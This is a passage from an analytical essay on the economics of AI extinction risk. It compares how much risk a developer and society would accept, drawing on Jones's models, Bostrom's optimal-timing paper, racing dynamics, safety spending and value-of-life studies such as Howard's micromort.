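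Halving mortality raises the limits far more, because an extra year of life doesn't lose its value as people get richer. Jones describes the risk of dying from AI and the risk of dying from other causes, such as cancer, as "in the same units", since only the total risk matters to a person.

Lashkari's comments raise a problem with the choice of γ. Studies find that the VSL rises by 0.5% to 1% when income rises by 1%. In Jones's formula, that implies a γ of only about 0.3 to 0.8, lower than any value in the table. At a γ of 0.5, the planner in the first model would never switch off an AI with 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, and humanity would almost certainly die out. That seems absurd, so evidence from ordinary differences in income is probably a poor guide to enormous increases in wealth. Still, the cautious limits of 2% to 5% come from an assumption about γ that data on the value of life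 don't support.

### From the planner to the developer

Jones calculates what a planner should do for a population of identical people, and Barnett infers that a developer, being one of those people, would do the same, although neither model includes a developer. The inference is valid if developers have the same stake as everyone else, but the model assumes that they do, so it can't show it.

Jones himself doesn't draw Barnett's conclusion. In his later paper on safety spending, he writes that there are "clearly huge externalities to the actions taken by the A.I. labs". He thinks that without intervention the outcome is almost certainly Pareto inefficient, meaning that a different arrangement could make some people better off and nobody worse off. In his slides from August 2025, he asks how to get AI labs to internalise the risk of extinction, which suggests he thinks they don't already.

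Developers and the public differ most obviously in what they gain. In the formula gap = sN(1 + f), the two limits coincide if future people don't count and the developer gets an equal share of the gains, 1/N. The founder in the earlier example received 0.22% of the gains, which is 18 million times an equal share.

Barnett's side has a good reply, which is that the formula greatly exaggerates the inequality because it measures gains in dollars. Suppose that the developer and the public all start with an average American's consumption, and that γ is 2. Suppose also that a successful launch doubles the public's consumption for life and makes the developer's infinite. The public's limit is then about 8% and the developer's about 14%, a gap of only 2, compared with 18 million. Even with logarithmic utility, a developer whose consumption rose a billionfold would have a limit of 78%, against 10%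 for the public, a gap of about 30.

But the reply works only if ordinary people gain a lot. If the launch is worth just $55 to each of them, as in the founder's example, the social limit is still about 1 in 180,000. A developer with a limit of 14% would then accept a risk about 30,000 times too high. So the small-gap view is much more plausible for a system that transforms the economy than for a slightly better version of an existing product. It is also less plausible when a rival would soon offer the same benefits, because the public then gains only from getting them a little earlier.

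The assumption that a developer shares the danger equally with everyone else is safer, at least for extinction. Lashkari asks about existential catastrophes that don't end in death, such as mass unemployment or a concentration of economic and political power. A developer could survive either and might even benefit from the second, so Barnett's argument is no reason to expect caution about them.

### Different people, different limits

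Even if AI gave everyone the same percentage gain, rich and poor people would disagree about how much risk to accept. Jones points out that poorer people benefit more from extra consumption and are more willing to gamble for it. In his first model, with γ at 2 and a 1% yearly risk, an American who consumes 57% more than average would refuse to use the AI. One who consumes half the average would want to use it for more than 11 years, at a total risk of about 11%. A rich developer who gained only the same percentage as everyone else would therefore accept less risk than the public would.

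However, the model gives implausible results for the world's poor. With γ at 2, utility falls to zero at one seventh of average American consumption, or about $5,700 a year on Jones's figures. A large part of humanity lives on less than that, so the model implies they would be better off dead, which they plainly don't believe. Jones's limits describe a society of Americans, but extinction would kill everyone else too.

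Developers may also be more willing to take risks than other people. Next to the 33% result for logarithmic utility, Jones asks in his slides, "Maybe entrepreneurs are not very risk averse?" Curvature partly measures this, because someone who keeps valuing extra money as they get richer has more reason to gamble for it. Suppose a developer and the public had the same wealth, gains and chance of dying, but the developer had a γ of 1.01 and the public had a γ of 2. They would accept risks of up to 35% and 4.9% respectively for a launch that brought 10% growth, a gap of about 10. For infinite consumption, the gap would be about 185.

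In the first model, a planner who cares greatly about people not yet born stops at the same point as one who doesn't care about them at all. Later generations would also enjoy the higher consumption, so the discount rate cancels along with the population. In the second model, concern for them does change the stopping point, because growth continues without AI and later generations would become rich anyway.

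The gap can be small, and either the selfish person or the planner may accept more risk. Suppose that without AI, births balance deaths at 1% a year. For a launch that brings 10% growth, with γ at 2, an average person who counts only their own lifetime would accept an extinction risk of about 5.5%, while the planner would accept 4.9%. If the launch also halves mortality, the selfish person's limit rises to about 22% and the planner's to 29%. The planner now accepts more risk because longer lives with an unchanged birth rate make the population grow, which the selfish person doesn't value. The gap can become much larger when the planner hardly discounts the future.

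Jones also concedes that his planner, like a selfish individual, treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to 10% of people dying. Lashkari asks whether human extinction is just the death of all individuals. If it is worse than that, the planner's limit on acceptable risk is too high, and the gap is larger than the model implies.

Differing beliefs also cause problems, even among developers who want what is best for the public. If any one of several developers can launch alone, the most optimistic one decides for everybody, which researchers call the unilateralist's curse. Barnett replies that the curse does harm mainly when the project is bad, and that if regulators can veto good projects, the most pessimistic regulator may block something valuable. That is true, but a mistaken veto usually leaves time to reconsider, while a mistaken launch might not. Elsewhere, Barnett acknowledges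 that only a small number of people are making the decision about AI.

### Paying for safety

Cancellation works for launching because everyone shares the gains and the danger. With safety spending, everyone benefits but one party pays. By Jones's calculation above, removing a 1% risk of extinction is worth $100,000 per person, or about $34 trillion to 340 million Americans. If a test that would remove the risk cost $1 million, a self-interested developer who had to pay for it personally would refuse, because it would be worth only $100,000 to them.

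A self-interested developer would still fund some safety work. A founder rich enough to have a VSL of $1 billion would spend up to $10 million to remove the same risk. If 5,000 employees with ordinary VSLs could agree to act together, they would spend $500 million. Companies also have a commercial reason to do any safety work that makes their products more reliable. These sums would cover a lot of testing, but a developer considering only their own survival would stop spending long before the benefits to everyone ran out.

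Jones's 2025 paper calculates how much society should spend. A person with income y spends x on reducing the risk and consumes the rest. Writing p(x) for the remaining risk of extinction and L for the discounted utility of the person's future life, the aim is to maximise

u(y − x) + (1 − p(x)) × L

Spending on safety should rise until the utility lost today from the last dollar equals the utility it saves in expected future life. In the baseline case, the extinction risk over the next ten years is 1%, and safety work can eliminate at most half of it. Spending a whole year's GDP would achieve half of that maximum reduction, lowering the risk to 0.75%.

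Even when spending reduces risk this inefficiently, the best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. The best choice is 8.3% of GDP if the initial risk is only 0.5%, and 23.2% if it is 2%. For comparison, Lashkari puts all US investment in AI at about 1% of GDP.

These figures are very uncertain. Nobody knows how much risk a dollar of safety research removes, and Jones chose his values to cover a wide range of possibilities. Across 10 million simulations with different values, optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of them, because the risk was very small or the spending reduced it too little. Lashkari also questions Jones's comparison with Covid-19, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP when faced with a 0.3% risk of death. Covid deaths were concrete and the costs of preventing them well defined, while the danger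 from AI is more speculative and it is less clear what to spend the money on. In the published version, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones keeps his conclusion about spending at least 1% of GDP a year.

A self-interested developer wouldn't spend the same, because Jones's selfish person represents the whole population. In the formula, N people each spend x, and the risk depends on the total, Nx. When this person decides to spend another dollar, the other 340 million people do too, whereas a real developer's extra dollar adds only one dollar to the total.

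In Jones's baseline case, the first dollar that everyone spends gives each person about $3 worth of safety. If one American spends a dollar alone, it still buys about $3 worth of safety, but the benefit is spread over 340 million people, so the spender gets back less than a hundred-millionth of a dollar. Under Jones's own rule for when to spend nothing, each person acting alone would therefore spend nothing, even though the same preferences justify spending 15.8% of GDP collectively.

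A tax could make everyone pay together, as the model assumes. Jones has suggested taxing GPUs, the chips that run AI systems, to fund safety research (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026).

### Waiting for more tests

Developers can also make a launch safer by delaying it, but then the public has to wait for the benefits too. In Jones's second model with 10% growth, unchanged mortality and γ at 2, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by about 0.2 percentage points. With logarithmic utility, it would have to lower the risk by about 0.7 points. A developer with no rivals, and with the same stake as everyone else, would make nearly the same choice as society, which supports the small-gap view in this case.

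If a developer delays and its customers leave for a rival, the developer loses their business, but for society this is mostly a transfer because the rival gains it. The developer therefore loses more from delay than society as a whole does.

The researcher Carl Shulman made this objection in the same discussion. A company whose models are a few months behind may lose money on every sale while its competitors earn margins of 50%, so it may need to keep up to survive. As in the earlier example of a rival who may launch anyway, a company also considers only the risk it adds. Suppose a rival's launch would carry a 5% risk, and a company could launch first at 6% by skipping some tests. That company weighs the advantage of being first against one extra percentage point. The rival may then treat 6% as the new baseline and skip some tests of its own. These increases can add up to a very large risk,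 even though each looks small to the company responsible for it.

Shulman adds that some leaders want more than profit. Elon Musk helped found OpenAI largely because he feared what Google's leaders might do with AGI. Barnett answers that Musk is unusual, and that executives such as Google's Sundar Pichai and Microsoft's Satya Nadella are conventional businesspeople who want market share and profits. This helps his case less than he suggests, because delay would lose these executives the market share they want.

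Barnett concedes that being slightly ahead can decide whether a company goes bankrupt or makes enormous profits, and that labs may take more risk as a result. But he doubts that the best pace for society is meaningfully slower than the actual one. He argues that export controls, tariffs and regulation already slow AI down, and that they have their own externality, because the delay harms the whole world while the politicians responsible get the credit. However, the pressure to race and the policies that slow AI down don't necessarily cancel out. A tariff that delays a dangerous system by a year makes it no safer unless someone uses the year for safety work, and a company racing to catch up has little reason to do that.

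He also argued that if labs really wanted everyone to slow down but felt forced to race, they would lobby for measures that slowed all of them at once. In May 2025, he knew of no lab that did. This is a reasonable test, but its result can change from year to year, and a lab might stay silent because it thinks such measures would fail or would bind only the companies that obey them.

The two men agree more than their exchange suggests. Shulman puts the chance of a disastrous outcome from AI above 10%, but he wouldn't want a permanent ban and doubts that most companies or governments would, even if they could coordinate. He does think most leaders who expect to build AGI would like a year or two for safety testing and engineering as they approached it, if competition allowed.

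## The view that self-interest alone accepts a high risk

On a third view, a developer with no fortune to gain might still accept a high risk of extinction, because a successful launch could save their life. Someone with 40 years left will die anyway, but if advanced AI could cure ageing, launching it would risk those 40 years for a chance of living for centuries. This fits Jones's finding that halving mortality raises the acceptable risk far more than extra wealth does.

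The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the fullest version of this argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human. Bostrom cites a much simpler model by Binder (2021), which is the easier place to start.

### When to stop waiting

Binder's model is about when to launch an AI system. Suppose a launch today would kill everyone with probability p, and safety research reduces p at a rate of λ (lambda) a year. Waiting makes the launch safer, but something else may kill you first. The yearly chance of that is the *background hazard*, κ (kappa). For a person, it is the chance of dying of any cause if nobody launches the system. For humanity, it is the chance of extinction from other causes, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic.

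The chance of surviving t years and then having a successful launch is

e^(−κt) × (1 − p)

Another year of waiting lowers the first factor by a fraction κ and raises the second by a fraction λp/(1 − p). Waiting is worthwhile until the two are equal, which happens when

p/(1 − p) = κ/λ, or p = κ/(κ + λ)

Suppose the risk has fallen to 20% and λ is 10%. One more year of research would cut the risk by about two percentage points, raising the chance of a successful launch from 80% to 82%, an improvement of one fortieth. Someone with a 1-in-40 chance of dying during that year would only break even by waiting, so 20% is the highest risk they would accept.

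| Whose survival counts | Background hazard (κ) | Highest risk accepted | Wait if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity | 0.1% a year | 1% | 39 years |
| A government that fears a nuclear war | 1% a year | 9% | 17 years |
| A person with 40 years left | 2.5% a year | 20% | 9 years |

The hazards for humanity and the government are only illustrations, but a person's hazard must be much higher than humanity's. Measured in odds, the risk a person would accept is 25 times the risk humanity would accept, which is the ratio of their background hazards in this example. This gap doesn't depend on money, and the developer shares the danger fully with everyone else.

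The best launch date for the person differs from the best date for humanity. The person has a 64% chance of living to see a successful launch if it comes after nine years, compared with 37% if it comes after 39 years. For humanity, the chance of a successful launch rises from 79% at nine years to 95% at 39.

These limits are lower than they would be if the only alternative were never to launch. If safety research stopped making progress, λ would be zero and the formula would give a limit of 100%. A constant hazard kills everyone eventually, so even a tiny chance of escaping it would be better than none. (The model counts only the chance of reaching the good outcome and ignores the value of the years before it.)

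Binder's model also implies that sharing safety techniques could backfire. Suppose a system carries a 30% risk, and a newly published technique cuts this to 8%. Humanity should still wait, because its limit is 1%. But a government with a limit of 9% would now launch.

Without the technique, though, the same government would have reached 9% through its own research in about 12 years and launched then, at a slightly higher risk. Publishing therefore does harm only if something useful would have happened during those 12 years, such as an international agreement or a more careful developer finishing first. That is possible, but the technique also makes the system safer for everyone, so the model is a weak reason to keep safety research secret.

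### Forty years against fourteen hundred

Bostrom thinks building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient than like Russian roulette, a common comparison. About 170,000 people die every day. Reversing the title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he writes that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies." He takes a *person-affecting view*, which counts only the interests of people who already exist.

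His simplest model compares launching now with never launching. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. Healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries have about a 0.07% chance of dying each year, and anyone who kept that mortality rate for life could expect to live another 1,400 years or so. Suppose a successful launch would give everyone that rate. Launching then raises life expectancy if

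(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below 97%. This is the earlier formula for the private limit, with years of life in place of utility. If the launch added only 20 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If it also made each year twice as good, it would be 67%.

The 97% limit assumes that a year of life in the distant future is worth as much as next year, but many people value distant years less. If they discount the future at a rate ρ, the rest of a life with a yearly hazard κ is worth 1/(κ + ρ) years lived now. At a discount rate of 3%, the value of an ordinary remaining life falls from 40 years to 18.2, and the value of a 1,400-year life falls from 1,400 to 32.6. The limit on acceptable risk therefore falls from 97% to 1 − 18.2/32.6, or 44%. It is 61% at a discount rate of 1.5% and 32% at 5%.

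The limit also depends on how the risk of death is spread over time. In the formula, the chance of dying is the same every year, so some people with "40 years left" die next year and others live for another century. A person certain to live exactly 40 more years would have more to lose in the near future, and with the 3% discount rate their limit would be 28%.

Bostrom also considers people for whom each additional year is worth a little less than the one before. He notes that few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately, even if winning also paid $10,000. He models this by valuing a life at its length raised to the power of 0.74, a typical estimate from health economics. The limit then falls from 97% to 93% without discounting, and from 44% to 35% with it.

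That estimate still seems to overstate the risk people would accept. It values a doubled lifespan at 1.67 times an ordinary one, so a person would accept a 40% chance of immediate death to get it. Hardly anyone would take that bet either. Studies of ordinary lifespans may be a poor guide to how people value centuries of life, just as data on ordinary incomes were a poor guide to infinite wealth.

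Even so, all these limits are far above AI researchers' median estimates of 5% or 10% in the survey Jones cites. A self-interested person who believed those estimates and expected a successful launch to cure ageing would rather launch immediately than never, though launching later is a more realistic alternative than never launching.

### Waiting for a safer system

When Bostrom lets people wait for safety research, their limits fall a great deal. Let κ₁ be the yearly chance of dying after a successful launch. It is then best to launch once the risk has fallen to

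(κ − κ₁)/(κ + ρ + λ)

Without discounting, this is almost the same as Binder's limit, because κ₁ is tiny. The table applies the formula to a person with 40 years left who doesn't discount the future, when the risk starts at 50%.

| Yearly reduction in risk | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.4% |
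| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.0% |

Waits are longest when research progresses at a moderate rate, because waiting achieves little if research is very slow, and very fast research soon removes most of the risk. Discounting the future at 3% makes people wait longer, because they care less about the centuries they might gain. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, this discounting raises the best wait to about 11 years and lowers the risk at launch to 15%.

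If life after the launch would also be twice as good, impatience becomes a reason to launch sooner. The wait falls to about seven years, and the risk at launch rises to 25%. But nobody in this example should launch at a risk above 34%, however good the new life might be. If it is good enough, only the chance of reaching it matters, and waiting improves that chance as long as the risk is above 34%.

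Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once developers have a finished system to study, and then to slow down as they solve the easier problems. He therefore favours a short pause between building the system and deploying it.

Suppose research on the finished system cuts the risk at a rate of 70% a year for four months, then 25% a year for the next twelve, and only 5% a year after that. The person in the table would wait 16 months and then launch. The risk would halve in that time, from 20% to 10%, for example, or from 50% to 25%. The pause is well worth having, but it ends when progress becomes too slow to justify more waiting for someone who might die in the meantime, whether or not the system is safe by then.

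Safety research is so productive once a system is finished that speeding up development can even be worthwhile. Bostrom's slogan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

He also models a developer who doesn't know how dangerous the system is. At the start, the developer considers seven levels of risk between 1% and 99% equally likely, with an average of 50%. Each time safety work cuts the risk by a fifth, the developer runs a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to the remaining risk. By the first test, the average risk is 40%. A pass would lower the developer's estimate to 24%, and a fail would raise it to 64%. The developer should therefore launch sooner if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing. Testing helps only if developers are willing to change their plans when a test goes badly.

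In practice, a pause may be hard to arrange. Bostrom is most attracted to a pause in which the leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions, because such a pause needs no regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. But he thinks current leads last only a few months, so a 16-month pause would require cooperation between competitors. He warns that a government ban could move the work to military projects or less careful countries, or could become permanent. So he says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

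### The old, the young and the badly off

People with less time left have less to lose. The next table returns to the choice between launching now and never launching.

| Years left | No discounting | 3% discount rate | 3% discount rate and life twice as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 96% | 34% | 67% |
| 40 | 97% | 44% | 72% |
| 20 | 99% | 62% | 81% |
| 10 | 99% | 76% | 88% |

Age matters even more when people can wait. In an online exchange about pausing AI, one participant in their mid-twenties wrote that slowing down was very much in their own interest, because they were very unlikely to die of natural causes in the next 20 years. Another replied that a typical 25-year-old American man has a 4.3% chance of dying before 45, and that this was about equal to their own estimate of the chance that AI would kill them within 20 years.

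The younger participant then imagined a launch in two years with a 2% risk of killing everyone, which a 20-year pause would reduce to 1%. The pause would lower a person's risk of dying from AI by one percentage point but add about four points of risk from other causes. The participant could see that it might not be worthwhile for a selfish person, though they also cared about humanity's survival.

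But a 4.3% chance of dying during the pause is worth accepting if the pause reduces the risk from AI enough. Suppose that risk is 20% and research cuts it at a rate of 10% a year. The 25-year-old has an 80% chance of surviving a launch now. After 20 years, the risk will have fallen to 2.7%, and their chance of surviving both the wait and the launch is 93%. A 4.3% chance of death over 20 years is only about 0.2% a year, far less than the 2.5% that Bostrom's formula gives the average person. With a 0.2% annual chance of death, Binder's limit is about 2%. A healthy young developer who cares only about their own survival should therefore be quite cautious, as long as safety research keeps making progress.

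The exchange also covered older relatives, who might not live through a long pause. Bostrom thinks such attachments may roughly cancel out, since a grandmother might accept a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while they might accept an earlier one for hers.

In his view, people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally prefer an earlier launch. They have less to lose and more to gain, and some of them can't wait for better odds. A prioritarian planner, who gives extra weight to the worst-off, would therefore launch earlier than one who weighs everyone equally.

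This conclusion depends on who counts as badly off. A planner might favour the old because they have few years left, or the young because they have had few so far. Bostrom considers a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30, and a single dose of a treatment that would let one of them live to 50. He sees no reason to prefer the 10-year-old just for having lived less time, and suggests comparing the total lengths of their lives instead.

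Bostrom describes what he calls the "full cup" view, that a life of about 70 years is complete and further years add little. A planner who accepted this view would launch much later, because an early launch might take away the young's chance of a full life and would offer the old little. Bostrom rejects the view. He argues that people may tire of life at 80 because of illness and loneliness, which a successful AI might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in return for excellent health.

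The study is good evidence against the full-cup view, but it also weakens his claim that the old and sick have little to lose. These patients valued their remaining time highly even in poor health. Some might still take the gamble for centuries of youth, but their age or diagnosis isn't enough reason to assume they would.

### When the private and social limits agree

The longevity argument raises the social limit as well as the private one. If a successful launch gives everyone the same longer life, the size of the population cancels out, as it did in Jones's first model. A planner who counts only living people would then accept the same extinction risk as a self-interested person with an average number of years left (97%, or 44% with discounting).

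A difference in age changes this only modestly. If a developer has 10 years left to live and the public has an average of 40, the gap is about a factor of 4 at any discount rate. A developer with 60 years left would be more cautious than the planner.

Unequal access to treatment can matter much more. Suppose the developer would certainly live for 1,400 years after a successful launch, but only one person in ten would get the treatment. The average lifespan would rise from 40 years to 176, so the planner's limit would be 77%. The developer's limit would still be 97%, which makes the gap 10. If only one person in a hundred got the treatment, the planner's limit would be 25% and the gap would be 100.

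Delayed access does less damage than exclusion. If the public received the treatment 20 years after the developer, the gap would be only about 1.7 without discounting and 3 at a 3% discount rate. Bostrom mentions that people who take part in a successful launch might gain disproportionate profits and glory, but he leaves that question out of his paper. This is an important omission for anyone applying his results to developers.

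The limits can also differ if the planner cares about people not yet born. An online post, *Possible Divergence in AGI Risk Tolerance between Selfish and Altruistic agents*, describes a choice between launching AGI today with a 50% risk of extinction and launching it in 70 years with a 1% risk. A selfish 55-year-old would almost certainly be dead in 70 years, so they might prefer to launch today for a 50% chance at thousands of blissful years. An altruist would find it abhorrent to risk every future generation for the sake of the people alive now.

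One reader of the post replied that the divide is between people who do and don't give great weight to the distant future, not between altruists and egoists. On Bostrom's assumptions, the reader is right. An immediate launch at a 50% risk would give the people alive today an average of 700 more years each. Waiting 70 years would give them about 270, because most of them would die before the launch. An altruist who cared equally about everyone alive, but about nobody else, would therefore also choose to launch immediately.

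Both choices become less clear if people discount the future. At a 3% discount rate, a 55-year-old with 30 years left would be almost indifferent between the coin toss and an ordinary remaining life.

### Consent and people's actual wishes

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström names Bostrom as one of the strongest influences on his thinking about AI, but finds Bostrom's paper reckless. Bostrom became known partly for arguing that extinction is especially terrible because of the enormous number of people who might live in the future, but he leaves them out of this paper. He openly acknowledges this, but Häggström calls the acknowledgment "a kind of deniability clause" that would let Bostrom disown any alarming policy as merely the result of a calculation.

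In the online discussion of the paper, Bostrom said he didn't think the person-affecting view was correct, all things considered. He thought it might be one component of a more plausible view, and so worth studying separately. Another critic predicted that people would quote the paper without its qualifications. Bostrom agreed that this was plausible and said the same had happened to much of his work.

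Häggström also objects that the paper mostly counts people's wellbeing rather than what they want. He doubts that an average person would agree to a 95%, 20% or even 1% risk of an AI apocalypse for a chance of living to 1,000. He thinks developers should have the informed consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population before launching a superintelligence, and complains that Bostrom doesn't mention consent.

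One commenter made a similar point about the surgery comparison, in which a planner seemed to be deciding for the patient. Bostrom replied that the patient would presumably make the final decision, but could still benefit from an analysis of the odds. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't justify a developer who acts on the result, because a surgeon who believes an operation is in the patient's interest still needs the patient's consent.

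### A deal that kills most people

Another commenter pointed to a footnote in which Bostrom says that the probability of doom could also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. Under that reading, a treatment could certainly kill 97% of people and let the other 3% live for another 1,400 years. Everyone's life expectancy at the start would rise from 40 years to 42, so the simplest model favours the treatment. Most people would find it monstrous, but a 97% chance of killing everyone seems even worse to anyone who cares at all about future generations, because the 3% who survive the treatment could rebuild.

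Bostrom answered that he never meant to show that a 97% risk was "acceptable". The simple model shows only that a launch would increase life expectancy if the risk were no higher than that. It leaves out many important considerations, some of which the later models include. He added that killing a random part of the population might differ morally from allowing technology to progress, even if the consequences were equally good. The treatment would also leave people with very unequal lifespans, whereas a failed launch would kill everyone.

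The commenter replied that the objection also applies to the later models, though with smaller numbers. In the earlier example, where the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best choice is to launch when the risk reaches 32%, which corresponds to killing about a third of humanity for the benefit of the rest.

Bostrom is right that he never recommended accepting a 97% risk, and critics who say he did are being unfair. His distinction between killing people and allowing progress is less convincing when applied to what a developer may do. A bystander who doesn't campaign for a ban allows progress to continue, but a developer who launches a system with a 32% chance of killing everyone comes much closer to imposing the treatment.

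### Other outcomes and other cures

Several commenters pointed out that a failed launch might lead to something worse than death, such as permanent servitude to an AI system or the people who control it. If failure would be as bad as a 1,400-year life is good, the limit falls from 97% to 49%. But Bostrom notes that a misaligned system, one whose goals differ from ours, might not kill everyone. In that case, people could tolerate a higher chance of misalignment than his limits suggest. Whether the limit should rise or fall depends on what life would be like for the survivors.

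People may also be able to live much longer without superintelligence. Bostrom considers the possibility that ordinary medicine or less powerful AI will greatly slow ageing. If people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, they would expect a lower risk of dying during a 50-year wait for a safer launch than during a 10-year wait at current death rates. One commenter complained that Bostrom works out the consequences of such a breakthrough without estimating its likelihood. The complaint is reasonable, because a good chance of other cures would make waiting much less dangerous. Others suggested cryonics, which means freezing bodies in the hope of reviving them later. Bostrom agreed that progress in cryonics or longevity medicine would be a reason to launch later, though he thought cryonics faced major social obstacles.

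### Attachment to children and to the world

People also want things that can't be measured in years of their own lives. One critic listed wanting their children to have happy lives, the world not to end, and to live in a world they understand. In response to the point about children, Bostrom cited his argument that attachments between old and young work in both directions. He suggested that a superintelligence might make the world easier to understand by explaining it better. He said the wish for the world not to end belonged in a separate analysis of how to minimise extinction risk, which he had set aside and might never write.

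That wish can change the answer a lot even when it is fairly weak. Another commenter proposed a test in which people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and research cuts it by 10% a year. A purely selfish person with 40 years left would launch after about nine years, at a risk of 19%, and would live another 910 years on average. Someone willing to give up a tenth of that would wait almost 20 years, when the risk would be about 6%.

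## How much money can compensate a rich developer for a risk of death

The three views disagree first about how much money is worth to the developer. The founder with $1 billion to gain had a private limit of 99% only because the simple formula values every dollar equally. Someone who is already rich gets little from another billion and has a very comfortable life to lose. Correcting for this lowers the limit by an amount that depends mostly on γ, the curvature of utility.

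### Why the price of a small risk can't be multiplied up

People who want $1,000 to accept a 1-in-10,000 risk of death wouldn't necessarily accept a 10% risk for $1 million, a thousand times as much. At 10%, they have a substantial chance of not being alive to spend the money. And if they live, the last dollars of a large payment are worth less to them than the first.

The next table gives the smallest payment, calculated with Jones's utility formula, that an average American would accept for a risk of death. This person consumes $40,000 a year, has 40 years left to live, and spreads the payment evenly over those years. At Jones's ratio of six, their VSL is $9.6 million.

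| Risk of death | VSL multiplied up | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $96,000 | $100,000 | $103,000 | $107,000 |
| 5% | $480,000 | $590,000 | $740,000 | $1.0 million |
| 10% | $960,000 | $1.5 million | $3.2 million | No sum is enough |
| 20% | $1.9 million | $5.6 million | No sum is enough | No sum is enough |

The VSL still gives a good estimate of the required payment at a 1% risk, but at a 10% risk with γ = 2, it gives less than a third of the correct amount. Allowing for the chance that the developer won't live to spend the money raises the payment only from $960,000 to $1.07 million. The rest of the gap arises because each extra dollar is worth less to the developer than the one before.

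Ronald Howard reached a similar result in a 1980 paper, *On Making Life and Death Decisions*, which Howard and Matheson (1984) reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*. Howard imagines a "black pill" that kills instantly and painlessly with some probability, and asks how much money a person would want to swallow it. His example is a 25-year-old man who consumes $20,000 a year and can expect to live another 46 years. For a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, the man wants $243, which implies a VSL of $2.43 million. His price stays roughly proportional to the risk up to about 1%, then rises faster. At 10.3% it becomes infinite, so no amount of money would persuade him to play Russian roulette with one bullet in six chambers, a risk of about 17%.

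The same man would pay at most $363,000 to escape certain death, because that is all he could raise by giving up his future consumption. Howard sees no contradiction, since a budget limits what people can pay for their lives but not how much money they can refuse. *The Value of Changes in the Probability of Death or Injury* (Jones-Lee, 1974) is an early source on how budgets limit what people will pay. An AI developer deciding whether to launch is selling safety rather than buying it, so the developer's budget doesn't keep the asking price finite.

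Howard also proposed a unit, the *micromort*, for a one-in-a-million chance of death. He thought a person could use a single price per micromort for risks up to about 1,000 micromorts, but not for much larger ones. The median estimates of 5% and 10% in the survey of AI researchers equal 50,000 and 100,000 micromorts.

### The economics of Russian roulette

Weinstein, Shepard and Pliskin concluded in *The Economic Value of Changing Mortality Probabilities* (1980) that there is no single value per life saved, because what people will pay depends on the size of the change in risk and on how much risk they already faced.

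A well-known puzzle shows why the starting danger matters. If you had to play Russian roulette with a six-chamber revolver, would you pay more to remove both bullets from a gun that holds two, or one bullet from a gun that holds four? The two offers are worth the same if money is useless to you once you're dead, though most people would pay more to remove both bullets.

The blog post *Another Rationality Test* (The Big Questions, 2011) explains the argument in steps. Removing both bullets from the first gun eliminates a one-in-three chance of death. Now suppose someone tosses a coin, kills you if it lands heads, and makes you face that same one-in-three chance if it lands tails. Your payment matters only if the coin lands tails, so you should offer as much as before. But paying now lowers your overall chance of death from two-thirds to a half, the same reduction as removing one bullet from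 the gun with four.

Pratt and Zeckhauser (1996), in *Willingness to Pay and the Distribution of Risk and Wealth*, call this the "dead-anyway" effect. People in great danger will spend freely on a little safety because they probably won't live to spend the money on anything else. A "high-payment" effect works in the other direction, since anyone who buys a lot of safety becomes poorer and values each remaining dollar more. In one of their examples, a community near a toxic waste dump might pay $1 million to prevent a tenth of an expected death, but a single resident who faced the whole 10% risk would be unlikely to pay that much.

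When someone accepts money in return for danger, the two effects both raise the payment they demand, instead of opposing each other. The developer may not live to spend the money, and each dollar of a large payment is worth less than the one before. Pratt and Zeckhauser confirm the second point in a footnote, where they say that concentrating a risk on fewer people raises the payments those people require to accept it.

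*The Dead-anyway Effect Revis(it)ed* (2002) objects that the effect depends on missing markets for annuities and life insurance. With good enough markets, people could promise away their estate in return for more income while they live, so less of their money would go to waste if they died. This objection is fair for a miner or a surgical patient, but it doesn't apply to a developer who might cause human extinction, because nobody would pay for a promised estate that they wouldn't survive to collect.

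Extinction also differs from an accident at work in that it leaves no one to inherit. A miner's savings still help the miner's children if the miner dies, which may be one reason miners accept the wages they do. Wage studies may therefore understate how much even a fairly selfish developer would want to be paid to run this risk.

Some people say they would refuse almost any deal. Blasco and Chichilnisky (2016), in *Risk aversion and Catastrophic risks*, discuss an experiment in which people imagined a billion identical pills, one of them deadly, and an offer of $220,000 to swallow one. In 1998 about half refused, which would be consistent with the VSL only if they valued their lives at more than $220 trillion. Some refused no matter how many harmless pills were in the pile.

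Blasco and Chichilnisky argue that ordinary expected utility can't explain people who refuse the pill at any odds, and suggest giving the worst outcome some extra weight however unlikely it is. But people who refuse the pill still face some chance of death, so the extra weight would apply to both choices and cancel. Howard's accident table puts the average American's risk of death from motor vehicles in 1966 at about 270 micromorts, or roughly one in a billion every two minutes. People who refuse the pill presumably still get into cars. The experiment is a good reason to distrust what people say about imaginary gambles with death, but it is weak evidence that a developer would refuse every risk.

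### A ceiling on the private limit

When γ is above 1, utility is bounded, so the private limit on risk cannot exceed 1 − u(c)/ū, however much money the developer stands to gain. Here u(c) is the utility of a year at the developer's present consumption, and ū is the utility of a year of infinite consumption in Jones's formula.

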